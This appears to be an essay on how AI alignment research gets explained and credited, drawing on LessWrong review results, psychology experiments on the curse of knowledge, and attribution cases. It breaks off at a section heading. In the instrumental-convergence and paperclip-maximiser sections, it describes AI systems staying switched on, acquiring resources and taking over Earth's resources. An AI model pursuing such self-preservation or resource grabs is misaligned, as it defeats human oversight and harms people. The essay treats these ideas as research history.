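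Winners of LessWrong's review get lasting publicity but not much else. Their posts appear on a permanent "Best of LessWrong" page and in spotlights at the top of the site. According to LessWrong's overview of the review, the first three rounds led to printed books and the first four to prizes, and since then the team has experimented with artwork on the winners' pages.

The review also rewards people for assessing others' work, which is itself a kind of distillation. Raemon thought earlier rounds gave people too little reason to write thoughtful reviews, because reviews disappeared from view soon after publication. Since the 2023 round, reviews with at least 10 karma have appeared beside the winning post wherever LessWrong spotlights it. This resembles the Alignment Journal's signed summaries, except that anyone can write a review.

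### Explanatory posts among the winners

The lists of winners allow a rough count of explanatory posts, meaning posts whose main purpose is to set out, organise or review other people's ideas. The count excludes authors' summaries of their own reports and posts that discuss other people's work mainly to argue against it. The sorting relies largely on titles and short descriptions, so another reader might classify a few posts differently.

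In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025), 27 of the top 50 posts are about AI, and four of those are explanatory.

| Place | Post | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques" | Wentworth's work on abstraction |
| 24th | "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment: An In-Depth Explanation" | A plan by the researcher known as davidad |
| 42nd | "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick" | A mathematical theory of learning |
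| 46th | "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety" | The whole field, in an early edition of Arb Research's review |

A fifth, Holden Karnofsky's account of a discussion with Nate Soares about a key difficulty in alignment, is borderline.

The post on Wentworth's work is the most encouraging of the four. Wentworth had cited his own research on abstraction as an example of work that needed a distiller. Voters ranked this post, written by other people, above his own mathematical post on the subject, which came 17th. But it also criticised the theory, so its success may be due as much to the criticism as to the explanation.

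The full 2023 ranking contains 214 posts, and about 70 of those below 50th place are also about AI. By a generous count, about six of these 70 (9%) mainly relay or organise other people's work, including a reading list and two posts that share someone else's article. The share among the winners is 15% to 19%. These numbers are too small to show that voters prefer explanations, but there is no sign that voters mark them down.

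The 2024 results are less favourable. LessWrong describes each winner in a few sentences. Of the 49 winners, sorted in the same way, 21 are mainly about AI and none of those is explanatory. The closest are two fictional dialogues that restate a familiar debate about whether training can give an AI the intended goals, and a reinterpretation of other researchers' experiment. The drop from four to none may be chance. If the four explanatory posts were distributed at random among the two years' 48 winning AI posts, all four would fall in 2023 about one time in eleven.

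Another post from 2024 suggests that explanations may do better in karma than in the review. It relayed a group of scientists' warning about the dangers of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The post has 338 karma on LessWrong, one more than the essay that came first in the review, but it is not among the review's 49 winners. Members may upvote a clear report when it comes out but, a year later, vote for the posts that changed how they think.

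### After Call For Distillers

The moderator who curated Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* wrote that they often gave people the same message and wanted to establish distillation as a way for newcomers to start contributing. They suggested that people improve LessWrong's wiki pages on AI, and hoped to build features to support distillation. About forty later posts and comments link to *Call For Distillers*, counting copies on both LessWrong and the EA Forum.

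The call did well partly because it was an original argument, and explanations did less well in that year's review. *Call For Distillers* appears in the results of the 2022 Review, but not among the thirteen leading nominees that *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists after the first stage. None of those thirteen mainly explains other people's work, and most are original arguments, such as Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal.

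The reviewer who later wrote of flinching at the word "distillation" explained that most of the people writing distillations were not yet skilled, so together their posts made good ones harder to find. The reviewer had sometimes encouraged people to distil as a way of learning, and still thought each post was reasonable as an exercise. The reviewer did not think the problem counted against Wentworth, who had asked people to develop specific skills. But it gives reason to doubt the moderator's hope that distillation would be a good first contribution, at least if newcomers publish everything they write.

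If the label "distillation" puts readers off, it also hurts the people who do the work well, much as the flood of AI-written surveys hurts careful survey writers. "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", an illustrated guide to a mathematical theory of cause and time, had 174 points by May 2024, while "A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)" had 15. This comparison can't show that the word caused the gap, because the posts cover different subjects and the second title also marks its post as a training exercise. But none of the 214 posts in the 2023 ranking, including the four explanatory winners, has "distillation" in its title, so good explainers may have learned to call their work something else.

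### Votes and careers

The forums correct one bias, the preference for novelty. Hiring committees and conferences usually judge work by what is new in it, while LessWrong's voters and moderators judge it by whether they want more like it. A good explanation can therefore compete with original research on LessWrong, and in 2023 several did.

Alignment forums replace that bias with a preference for readable posts on subjects many members care about. Expert explanations for small groups of specialists earn the least karma, and economic theory predicts these will be the scarcest. The annual review rewards them somewhat better because a few people can nominate a post and strongly support it, but a post needs more voters than that to win.

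The voting records also leave out explanations that nobody wrote. Authors who expect an explanation to get little attention may write something else, so the explanations on the site are probably the ones with the best prospects. The records don't include how long each post took, so they can't be used to calculate karma per hour. Comparing explanatory and original posts by the same authors, with the hours spent on each, would be more informative than any ranking.

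Clear writers probably earn more karma for both explanations and original arguments, so a popular explainer may gain nothing by choosing to explain. The forums could be rewarding good writers whatever they write about, which would leave those writers free to choose the subjects they find most interesting or prestigious.

Most voters are not employers, and no forum award leads automatically to a job or grant. However, voters and employers overlap more in alignment than in most fields. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, and other funders and researchers read the site, so a successful post can bring its author to funders' attention. But a funder judging whether an explanation was useful would learn more from the written reviews, where readers can describe how a post helped them, than from its karma.

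## Who writes the explanations: originators, specialists and newcomers

Explanations can come from originators, who explain their own results; specialists, such as Rob Miles, whose main job is explaining other people's work; or newcomers, who explain a subject while still learning it. These writers differ in how well they understand the material, how much time they have, how well they remember finding the subject hard, and what they want from writing about it. Karma can't show who is best placed to write the next explanation, because forum voters judge finished ones.

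The choice of writer affects what the field should pay for. If originators explain best, employers and venues should reward them for it. If specialists do, the field needs jobs for them. If newcomers can do it well enough, the field mostly needs experts with time to check their drafts.

### Originators

Originators know their ideas best, including the parts they never wrote down. Explaining an idea also tests how well they understand it. Olah and Carter wrote in *Research Debt* that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. A researcher who always leaves the explaining to others gives up this check.

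A mathematician commenting on *Call For Distillers* gave a similar reason for not excusing authors from explaining their own work. The commenter had worked in both arithmetic geometry, where authors are expected to make themselves understood, and enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. According to the commenter, enumerative geometers can sometimes move faster as a result, but with less rigour. This is one person's comparison, and the two fields may differ in other ways that affect rigour.

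The main reason to have someone else write an explanation is that originators have little time. Wentworth took two months to write up his result on abstraction, though he presumably did other things too. A LessWrong contributor who distilled one of his posts needed about three days, including two or three hours to understand the mathematics. Wentworth spent about two hours on conversations and drafts. Even if he could have written the same explanation in a day, delegating it saved him most of that day.

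The contributor was not satisfied with the explanation, though. It seemed to use far too many words on a fairly obvious point, and the contributor wondered whether Wentworth saw something deeper in the mathematics that two hours of conversation had not conveyed. The contributor also concluded that distillers should work on other researchers' ideas, since Wentworth already writes better than most people in alignment.

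Originators may also dislike simplifying their own ideas. In the 2022 LessWrong debate about exposition, one commenter suggested that a simple explanation can feel disrespectful to a difficult subject, and that it may hurt to see others learn in an hour much of what took you years. The commenter was guessing at other people's motives, but if the guess is right, paying originators to explain would only partly help.

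Wentworth's reasons were more practical. When someone asked whether he would pay for distillations of his work, he declined because he didn't want the overhead. He added that the target audience was "everyone except me", so other people were well qualified to offer the payments. An originator can tell whether a distillation is accurate, but can't read it as a newcomer would.

### Why experts misjudge beginners

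The "curse of knowledge" is people's difficulty in ignoring what they know when they judge what others know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) measured it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They asked 51 business students to forecast eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports on each company. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and guessed the forecasters' average prediction. Their guesses tended to fall between the forecasters' average and the true figure.

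Camerer and colleagues expressed the error as a weight, w:

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × forecasters' average

If w is 0, the guesser has completely set aside the extra information, and if it is 1, the guesser assumes that everyone else has it too. Suppose the forecasters expected earnings of $3 a share and the company earned $4. Someone who guesses that they predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4.

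Camerer and colleagues paid 32 students $1 for every guess within 10% of the right answer, but the students still showed the bias. Telling 13 of them the right answer after each guess made no difference. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets whose payout depended on the forecasters' predictions.

If originators misjudge their readers in the same way, rewarding them for clear writing would make them try harder without showing them where readers will get stuck. Feedback failed in this experiment, but it may still help writers. The students learned of their mistake about one company and then had to guess about another, whereas an author who watches a reader get stuck can rewrite that passage.

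In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) showed that even a short period of study can make people worse judges of what beginners know. In their first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying.

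| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the participants answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of how many others would know the answer | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between their estimates and the questions' actual difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A separate group of 100 students answered 44% of the questions correctly on average. The participants therefore overestimated other people's knowledge from the start, when they had only just seen the answers. As they learned, they overestimated it slightly more and became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. These changes are small, but they came from briefly studying trivia, and years of work on a theory might have a larger effect.

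Tullis and Feder concluded that the participants had lost useful clues. Before you study a question, whether and how quickly you can answer it helps you judge how hard others will find it. Afterward, you answer nearly everything fast, so your own experience is a much weaker guide. The participants did rely on their own experience less as they learned, and making them rely on it even less did not improve their estimates. Earlier researchers had tried warning people about the bias and telling them to take the other person's perspective, and neither worked.

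An originator probably can't recover a beginner's view by trying harder, and needs to get it from a beginner. Newcomers can preserve that view by writing down each point of confusion before they resolve it.

Practical skills show a similar pattern. OpenSesame, an online training company, summarises a 1999 study in which Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would need to learn tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. The more experienced people were, the more they underestimated the time. Asking them to recall their own learning, or giving them a list of common beginner problems, did not help. The experts broke the task into as many steps as beginners did, so they knew what a beginner had to do, but they misjudged how hard each step was.

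Experts can still teach some things better. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners explained to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But novices taught by experts did better on a different task of the same general kind, which Hinds and colleagues attributed to the abstract ideas the experts conveyed.

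This complicates the case for newcomers. People who read about Wentworth's work on abstraction seldom want to reproduce his proof. More often they want to apply the idea to another problem, which resembles the different task, where expert teaching helped. A beginner's concrete explanation could feel clearer, and probably win more karma, but leave the reader less able to use the idea elsewhere.

Hinds and Pfeffer later suggested that organisations could use people with an intermediate level of knowledge in place of experts. In alignment, a doctoral student who learned a theory last year would fit that description.

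### Specialists

Olah and Carter thought a healthy field needs distillers just as it needs theoreticians, experimentalists and research engineers. They did not think one person could clear a field's research debt by writing a textbook, because that person would not have enough energy to polish every idea. They also did not think less skilled people could do the work.

One commenter on *Call For Distillers* believed that many aspiring alignment researchers would not be good enough to do very effective research, and that many of them would be more useful as distillers or teachers. If Olah and Carter are right, there are few such people, because anyone who understands an idea well enough to explain it could probably do research too.

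The three-day distillation slightly supports the commenter's view, since understanding the mathematics took only about a tenth of the time. But that distiller found the point fairly obvious. Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it can't assign exact probabilities, is much harder. Another commenter, who enjoys mathematics, "bounced off" the posts that introduce it. A third noted that Kosoy and two colleagues had recently advertised a job much like that of an adjunct distiller. For such a theory, understanding may be most of the work, and someone who can't do research in the area may not be able to explain it.

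An adjunct distiller can get some of that understanding by asking. One commenter, who wrote Wikipedia biographies and was fairly good at explaining but fairly weak at mathematics, thought they could take on mathematical topics either by spending a long time learning the mathematics or by working very closely with someone who already knew it. Wentworth suggested that aspiring adjuncts try out the role by interviewing a researcher about one part of their work and writing it up before either side commits. He also thought that asking researchers for such a role works surprisingly well.

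The experiments suggest that an adjunct's usefulness may decline over time. A distiller who spends a year with one team will learn its vocabulary and assumptions, and may become as bad as the researchers at noticing what outsiders don't know. The team could deal with this by testing the adjunct's drafts on outsiders. An independent distiller who moves between subjects starts each one as a beginner, but has no originator on hand to correct mistakes.

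The people suited to explaining may also differ from those suited to research. According to Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a blogger's response to Olah and Carter, "Distillers aren't mountain climbers" but people who keep criss-crossing the same ground. If so, paying good researchers to distil will often put the wrong people in the job, and the field needs separate positions for people who enjoy going back over known ideas.

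Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that explaining is separate from research. One argued that researchers, like explainers, spend much of their time confused by something they have read and gradually becoming less confused, although they may not write up how they got there. Someone who is only trying to teach an idea may notice that it is wrong, which is a new finding. Another commenter thought people separate the two because they picture alignment as mathematics, where a theorem stands even if its author writes it up badly. Much of alignment theory is instead a long exchange of arguments, objections and clarifications, so it is hard to say where the research stops and the explaining starts.

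These objections are strongest for ideas that researchers still dispute. Anyone who explains a contested argument has to decide what its terms mean and which counterarguments matter, and these decisions can change the argument. The objections are weaker for a finished proof, where a distiller can add examples and motivation without changing the result. They also don't show that the same person should do both jobs. Goh, for instance, found gaps in his understanding while making diagrams for Distill, and a separate distiller might have found them too.

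If the objections are right, distillers should have the standing to correct the originator, a point missing from Wentworth's description of the role. One commenter asked whether the job should include spotting mistakes, and assumed that distillers would start only once there was some confidence in the original claims. In alignment, much of the writing that most needs explaining has never been peer reviewed, so distillers could wait a long time for that confidence.

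Few of the best-known explainers still specialize in explaining other people's work. Xu became a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano founded. Olah's team at Anthropic mostly explains its own findings. Callum McDougall, who won a prize in the Berkeley contest, took a research grant. Miles still explains other people's work, though AISafety.info nearly shut down. These people are better known than most distillers, so they probably had more chances to move into other work.

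Wentworth expected long-term specialists to become better distillers than people who did the work only temporarily. But of the two funders he recommended, the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, and the Long-Term Future Fund is closing.

Some organisations have made explaining part of a broader job. In 2022, an employee of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commented on Wentworth's post that its research assistants and fellows would do some distillation. Such a job gives explainers a salary and colleagues, which independent distillers lack. But if the employer judges its fellows mainly on new research, explaining will be the first thing they neglect when busy.

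### Newcomers

Newcomers understand the material least but have the strongest personal reason to write about it, because writing helps them learn. One commenter on *Call For Distillers* started out in alignment by spending a few months writing unoriginal explanations, and called it a great way to learn. The commenter later spent most of five months on another writing project and expected to have learned more from it than any reader would, which would make the time well spent even if nobody read the result.

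An explanation also gives a mentor something to judge, as when Wentworth assessed the Berkeley contest's winner. The EA Forum commenter grant called distilling a great way to build and demonstrate skill. Applicants with no research of their own have few other ways to show what they can do.

SERI MATS, where Wentworth was a mentor, made distillation part of its early training. One participant wrote an explanation of Evan Hubinger's "training stories", which describe how a training process is supposed to produce a safe model. An exercise like this could show a mentor whether a newcomer understood the kind of work they hoped to do.

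The Distillation for Alignment Practicum, a six-week course, tried to teach explaining as a skill in its own right. Its organisers, who included McDougall, wanted three to five groups for a trial in September 2022, each with three or four participants and a facilitator (*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, 2022). Participants needed to have finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a common introductory course, or to know as much already.

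In the first week, participants would discuss what makes a distillation valuable. In the second, they would study how successful researchers write and what made certain well-known technical papers compelling. In the third, they would learn how to understand the source material, including how to review literature and break down complex concepts. They would have a basic draft by the end of the fourth week and a full post by the end of the fifth. In the last week, they would review what had worked and discuss how to distil for a living.

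The organisers treated the course as an experiment because they were not sure what makes a distillation great. Each participant would form a view about what helps readers, test it by writing, and revise it. Wentworth had advised the organisers to rebuild an earlier version of the course from scratch. One applicant thought the new version was still too theoretical at the start, and suggested that everyone write something short in the first week and get feedback. Tullis and Feder's results give another reason to start writing early, since people lose their sense of what is difficult as they learn.

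That applicant also called distillation a "Plan B" in case a career in research engineering didn't work out. Wentworth expected many people to distil for a while on their way to research. Distilling temporarily is sensible for the individual, but it means that the people in the field who get good at explaining are often about to stop.

How long newcomers keep writing explanations could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each writer's first five explanations are weak and all later ones are good. If 20 newcomers each write two explanations and move on, the field gets 40 weak explanations and no good ones. If two of the 20 stay until they have written 20 each, the field gets 30 good explanations and 46 weak ones, though the weak ones still make the good ones harder to find.

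Experts can make newcomers' work more useful by checking it. grant argued that a newcomer can write a "good-not-great" distillation that directly helps readers, as long as a senior researcher checks it for errors, and that checking takes the researcher far less time than writing it would. Teaching someone to write well is much harder than catching errors, though. An EA Forum commenter discussing how to revive something like Distill warned that managing junior writers would be more work than writing everything yourself for at least the first six months. The commenter later thought this was too negative and said they would still be excited to see someone try.

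Outside alignment, a newcomer's distillation can count against its writer. One commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with more examples and full credit to the original author, and planned to put it on a blog. Users of a Reddit forum for academics said this would be plagiarism, and some said that anyone considering it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter had at first said they would "publish" the piece, which many took to mean in a journal, but most kept objecting after the commenter explained.

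Another commenter doubted that this reaction was typical, since academics generally like it when people try to understand their work. The commenter thought that a sentence naming the source would nearly always be enough. Readers of alignment forums are also used to the format. A student who wants a university post should probably still say clearly what the piece is, and perhaps ask the original author first.

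More recent training programmes, such as AE Studio's fellowship, mostly steer newcomers towards new results. Dovetail is an exception because its newcomers write explainers. An AI model can now produce a similar text, but newcomers would learn less than by writing it themselves, and a mentor would have to ask them questions to find out whether they understood it.

### Matching writers to material

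The best choice of writer seems to depend on how settled the material is and what readers want to do with it.

| Material | Best-placed writer | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A result the originator is still revising | The originator, or an adjunct distiller | Frequent conversation between them |
| A settled but difficult theory | A specialist | Time to learn it, and corrections from the originator |
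| Introductory ideas | A newcomer, or a specialist if the audience is large | An expert to catch errors |
| Practical instructions, such as how to run a standard experiment | Someone who has just learned to do it | Beginners to try them out |

This division rests mostly on comments by a few forum users, several of whom wanted to hire a distiller or become one. The experiments on teaching and prediction are better evidence, but they were about trivia, company earnings, mobile phones and circuits. The advice about practical instructions has the most direct support, because the circuit experiment tested something close to it. The advice about difficult theories has the least direct support and depends heavily on Olah and Carter's opinion that explaining takes as much understanding as research.

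Newcomers could help with the most difficult theories by reading drafts instead of writing them. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* suggested sitting beside someone from the intended audience while they read a draft and think aloud, and noting what works and what doesn't. This shows the writer a beginner's view, which experts can't reconstruct. Wentworth warned elsewhere that readers may only think they have understood, and suggested having them apply the idea. A writer could therefore end each session with a small problem that the draft doesn't solve.

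These tests would take little extra time. Distilling Wentworth's post took about 24 hours of the distiller's time, counting eight-hour days, and two hours of Wentworth's. If three newcomers had each spent an hour and a half reading a draft and trying a problem, with the distiller watching them one at a time, the total would have risen from 26 hours to 35, with no more of Wentworth's time.

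## Who gets the credit when an idea is popularised

A populariser is someone whose account of another person's idea is the one most people read. Readers can then give the populariser too much credit or too little. They may credit the populariser with the idea, as many people credit Schelling with a model of segregation that Sakoda had published first. Or they may see the populariser as a copyist living off someone else's work. Originators who expect to lose credit have a reason not to help distillers, and people who expect to be seen as copyists have a reason not to become distillers.

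### Fame, familiarity and names

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that well-known scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for comparable contributions. He named this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His main evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that readers of a joint paper remember the name they already know. He trusted their accounts partly because they had gained from the bias and so had no grievance.

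*The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (Merton, 1988) describes a pair of papers that the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together. Hubby was listed first on the paper about their method, which was cited about 310 times. Lewontin was listed first on the paper that applied the method, which was cited about 525 times. They blamed the gap on Lewontin's greater fame among the geneticists who read the papers, but those readers may also have found the results more useful than the method.

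Merton thought that the Matthew effect harmed unknown scientists but could help science, because a famous name gets an idea read. He cited research suggesting that any one chemist reads only about one in 200 articles in chemistry journals. One laureate worried that a student's paper might go unread if he left his name off, but that the student would get too little credit if he put it on. A famous populariser similarly brings an obscure originator's idea to more people, but under the populariser's name.

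Credit can also disappear. Merton used "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source. He thought many of these omissions were harmless because experts still know whose idea it was. Newcomers, however, do not know the source. Calhoun (2010) points out in *Robert K. Merton* that this happened to Merton himself, as many of his concepts passed into everyday speech and his scholarly contributions into sociologists' ordinary practice. The phrase "role model", for example, is his.

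The statistician Stephen Stigler made a broader claim in 1980: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." For example, Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did. Stigler's law fits its own claim, since he credited it to Merton. The law is partly a joke, and a list of misnamed discoveries can't show how often discoveries are named after the right person. Merton later admitted that his 1968 paper relied so heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been its co-author.

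### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume the following February. But many people associate the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and brought it to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

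Bostrom cited Omohundro, and researchers who expressed the argument mathematically in 2016 credited both men. But a populariser who renames an idea makes it harder to trace, even with a proper citation. The EA Forum's wiki has a separate entry for Omohundro's term, "basic AI drive", which recommends his papers and lists Bostrom's term, "instrumental convergence", only as a related topic.

Omohundro does not seem to have objected, and he may have benefited. Suppose 100 people read an original paper, and 2,000 people who have never heard of it read a popular book that cites it. If only one in ten of the book's readers remembers the citation, 300 people now credit the originator, three times as many as before. The other 1,800 credit the populariser. The originator has a much smaller share of the credit but more of it in total, and whether that feels like a loss probably depends on whether the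 originator cares about the share or the total.

The idea's origin is also unclear. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would generally have no reason to change it, because doing so would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. Omohundro's paper included a version of this point four years later. A February 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the suggestion that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Omohundro's contribution was to set out a range of such tendencies as one general argument. People who call him the originator are crediting him with that synthesis, which is close to what a good distiller does.

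### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Writers use it to show that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still be catastrophic. Academic authors usually cite Bostrom's 2003 paper, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, believes he thought of it first.

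| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | On the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky mentions an AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" |
| July–August 2003 | Bostrom presents his paper at a conference in Germany and posts it on his website |
| February 2004 | Yudkowsky uses the example on SL4, another mailing list |
| February 2018 | On a podcast, Yudkowsky says that as far as he knows the idea is his |
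| February 2023 | Yudkowsky offers $200 to anyone who finds an earlier message of his that he remembers writing |

Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention, but it doesn't settle who had the idea. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his example before March. The two men knew each other's work and could have discussed the idea, or they could have thought of it separately. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other points but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

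Nobody seems to have claimed the $200. A LessWrong user asked the AI model Claude to search the archives and found no mention of paperclips on SL4 before June 2004. But Yudkowsky (2004) discussed an AI that turns everything into paperclips in an SL4 message on 15 February, so the search missed at least one message and may have missed earlier ones.

Editors of a shared wiki have changed whom they credit with the paperclip maximizer idea. Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* retains older wording that credits Bostrom with describing it first. A revision credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, on another site that carries the wiki, credits Yudkowsky alone.

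Yudkowsky also objected to how people interpreted the example. Many readers think the programmers asked for paperclips and got them, which is a failure of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which the programmers wanted something else and training produced an AI with an arbitrary goal. His paperclips were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy that goal, and the wiki's editors renamed the idea the "squiggle maximizer" to make this clearer. One LessWrong user called the way they renamed it "terrible", because the familiar version has its own meaning and lessons, whatever its origin.

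The early texts don't clearly support either side. The March 2003 line does not explain how the AI got its goal. Bostrom used the example twice, first to show that an AI's goal could be completely arbitrary and later to illustrate a mistake by well-meaning programmers. *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate article by Yudkowsky and others, defines the agent by the number of literal paperclips it expects to exist. That definition fits either lesson, so readers who took the paperclips literally were not being careless.

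Many people now mention the paperclip thought experiment without citing a source. For example, the computer scientist Venkat Arun opens an essay on what a world of paperclip machines might be like by calling the idea a famous thought experiment, without naming an author. This looks like obliteration by incorporation. Merton's reassurance that experts know the source is weak here, because the experts disagree about who it is.

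### Superposition

A more recent case comes from interpretability research. Superposition is a neural network's way of representing more concepts than it has room for, by letting them overlap. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the list of numbers a model uses for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a blend of the lists for each meaning, and it already used the word "superposition". In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote in Distill about the same phenomenon in a network that recognises images.

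Most interpretability researchers now cite the account in *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They built networks small enough to study in full and worked out when superposition appears in them. They cited both earlier papers, and Arora and colleagues don't seem to have objected to how the credit was divided.

Citing only "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) for the idea of superposition misattributes its origin, but the paper is often the right citation for a claim about when superposition happens. The paperclip maximiser is a more troubling case because the populariser and the possible originator offered much the same example. The best-known account of an idea often adds something to it. A distiller who only makes the idea clearer has a weaker claim to citations than Elhage and colleagues, however many people the explanation helps.

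### When the explainer looks like a copyist

The commenter on *Call For Distillers* who faced accusations of plagiarism over a rewritten handbook chapter advised distillers to be "EXTREMELY CAREFUL" and to consider keeping their work private unless they were very confident that it was safe. The commenter warned that a distiller might persuade one academic that the work was legitimate, only for another to make the same accusation, and compared this to a lawsuit that ruins you even if you win.

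The commenter also had a theory about why the idea provoked people. Academics accept book reviews, summaries and literature reviews because these are established formats, and a literature review arranges many sources in a new structure. The chapter had one source, and the rewrite kept most of its structure. Someone who sees only the resemblance may think the writer was lazy or dishonest.

Merton argued that scientists give their findings away in exchange for recognition, so a citation gives them what they are owed, and using their work without one is plagiarism. By this reasoning, the accusation of plagiarism was wrong, because the commenter had credited the author with both the ideas and the structure. But a close rewrite could cause legal trouble even with a perfect citation, since a publisher may own the right to adapt a chapter. An explanation that takes only the ideas and builds its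 own structure avoids most of that risk.

This is one forum discussion, so it is very weak evidence of how often such accusations happen. The objectors were reacting to a description of the rewrite, and the chapter's author took no part. The commenter admitted that a couple of unusually sensitive users might have set the tone, but thought it more likely that many academics would agree with them. The reply that academics generally welcome such work is also just an impression.

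Distillers in alignment are unlikely to be accused of stealing ideas. Wentworth publicly listed the posts he would most like people to distil, and LessWrong voters ranked an explanation of his theory above his own post on it.

The problem is probably much more common in a milder form, where an employer accuses no one but gives a summary little weight because its ideas belong to someone else. The commenter compared a distiller to a painter who exhibits a copy of a van Gogh, and the comparison applies here too. An honest label protects the painter from a charge of forgery, but visitors still learn nothing about whether the painter can produce an original.

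### Ways of sharing credit

The easiest remedy is for the explainer to add a note naming the source, which takes a minute when the source is obvious. When it isn't, as with the paperclip maximiser, the search can take hours and still fail. Even with a note, readers may cite the explanation instead of the source, since reviews often draw citations away from the papers they cite.

Co-authorship gives both people formal credit, but readers tend to give more of it to the more famous author, which is known as the Matthew effect. If a newcomer explains a famous researcher's theory and they both sign, many readers will assume that the newcomer contributed little. If a famous writer explains a newcomer's theory, readers may overlook the newcomer. Some of the laureates in Merton's study refused to sign papers they had worked on, to protect their junior colleagues. Others moved their own names to the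 end, though one of them doubted that it helped, since people would credit him anyway. Junior authors who later did good work of their own tended to get proper recognition for the joint papers too, but this is little help to a distiller who never publishes original research. Co-authors also share responsibility for the text and can't judge it independently, as Distill's editors found when authors offered them co-authorship.

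A contribution statement is more precise. Elhage and colleagues, for example, list who ran which experiments and who wrote which parts. Such a statement could record that one person had the idea and another worked out how to explain it. It takes little time to write, though people may argue over the wording. Its main weakness is that few readers look at it, and citation counts don't reflect it. Even a brief acknowledgement can misdirect credit. One laureate told Zuckerman that when he doesn't recognise any of a paper's authors, he remembers the senior person they thank for advice and thinks of the work as coming from that person's laboratory.

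Asking the originator to check a draft improves accuracy as well as credit, and makes it hard for anyone else to call the work theft. It takes some of the originator's time, about two hours for the three-day distillation of Wentworth's post, and the explainer may wait weeks for a reply or never get one. Readers may also take a checked explanation for an endorsed one. The drawbacks are greatest when the explainer disagrees with the originator. The well-received post on Wentworth's theory both explained and criticised it, and a distiller who needed the originator's approval might have left the criticism out. An explainer can avoid this by asking only whether the draft states the idea correctly.

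## Are new ideas or digested ideas scarcer in alignment?

How much harm it does to give distillers too little credit depends on what alignment is short of. Research needs people to come up with ideas, people to digest them into a form others can use, and people to test and apply them. If digestion is the bottleneck, discouraging distillers slows the rest of the research. If the field mainly lacks workable ideas, or senior people to supervise newcomers, better explanations would help much less. Alignment researchers have argued for each of these views.

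### Too little digestion

Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each generation struggles to the top and adds a few stones, which makes the climb longer for the next. *Research Debt* treats this difficulty as a debt that excellent tutorials, reviews and textbooks could reduce, though people take it for granted and are even proud of it. Olah and Carter expect new ideas to be rough, like early engineering prototypes, but object that researchers usually publish them in that state and move on.

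They also think that digestion helps people who already know a subject, because good notation and pictures make it easier to reason. If so, distillers and originators are not really competing, since a better version of an old idea helps people come up with new ones.

The most concrete case from alignment is Wentworth's result on abstraction, which nobody else could use during the two months he spent explaining it. He also pointed out that writing explanations delays a researcher's next results, so a shortage of explainers can also reduce the supply of ideas.

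The field's fragmentation may be another sign that digested ideas are scarcer. Alignment's leading theorists mostly pursue separate programmes, and strong newcomers tend to start their own without speeding up the rest. Olah and Carter's argument predicts this when reading everyone else's work takes too much effort. But the theorists may instead have different intuitions about which of the many possible approaches to pursue. In that case, each could understand the others' work perfectly and still have no use for it.

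### Too few workable ideas

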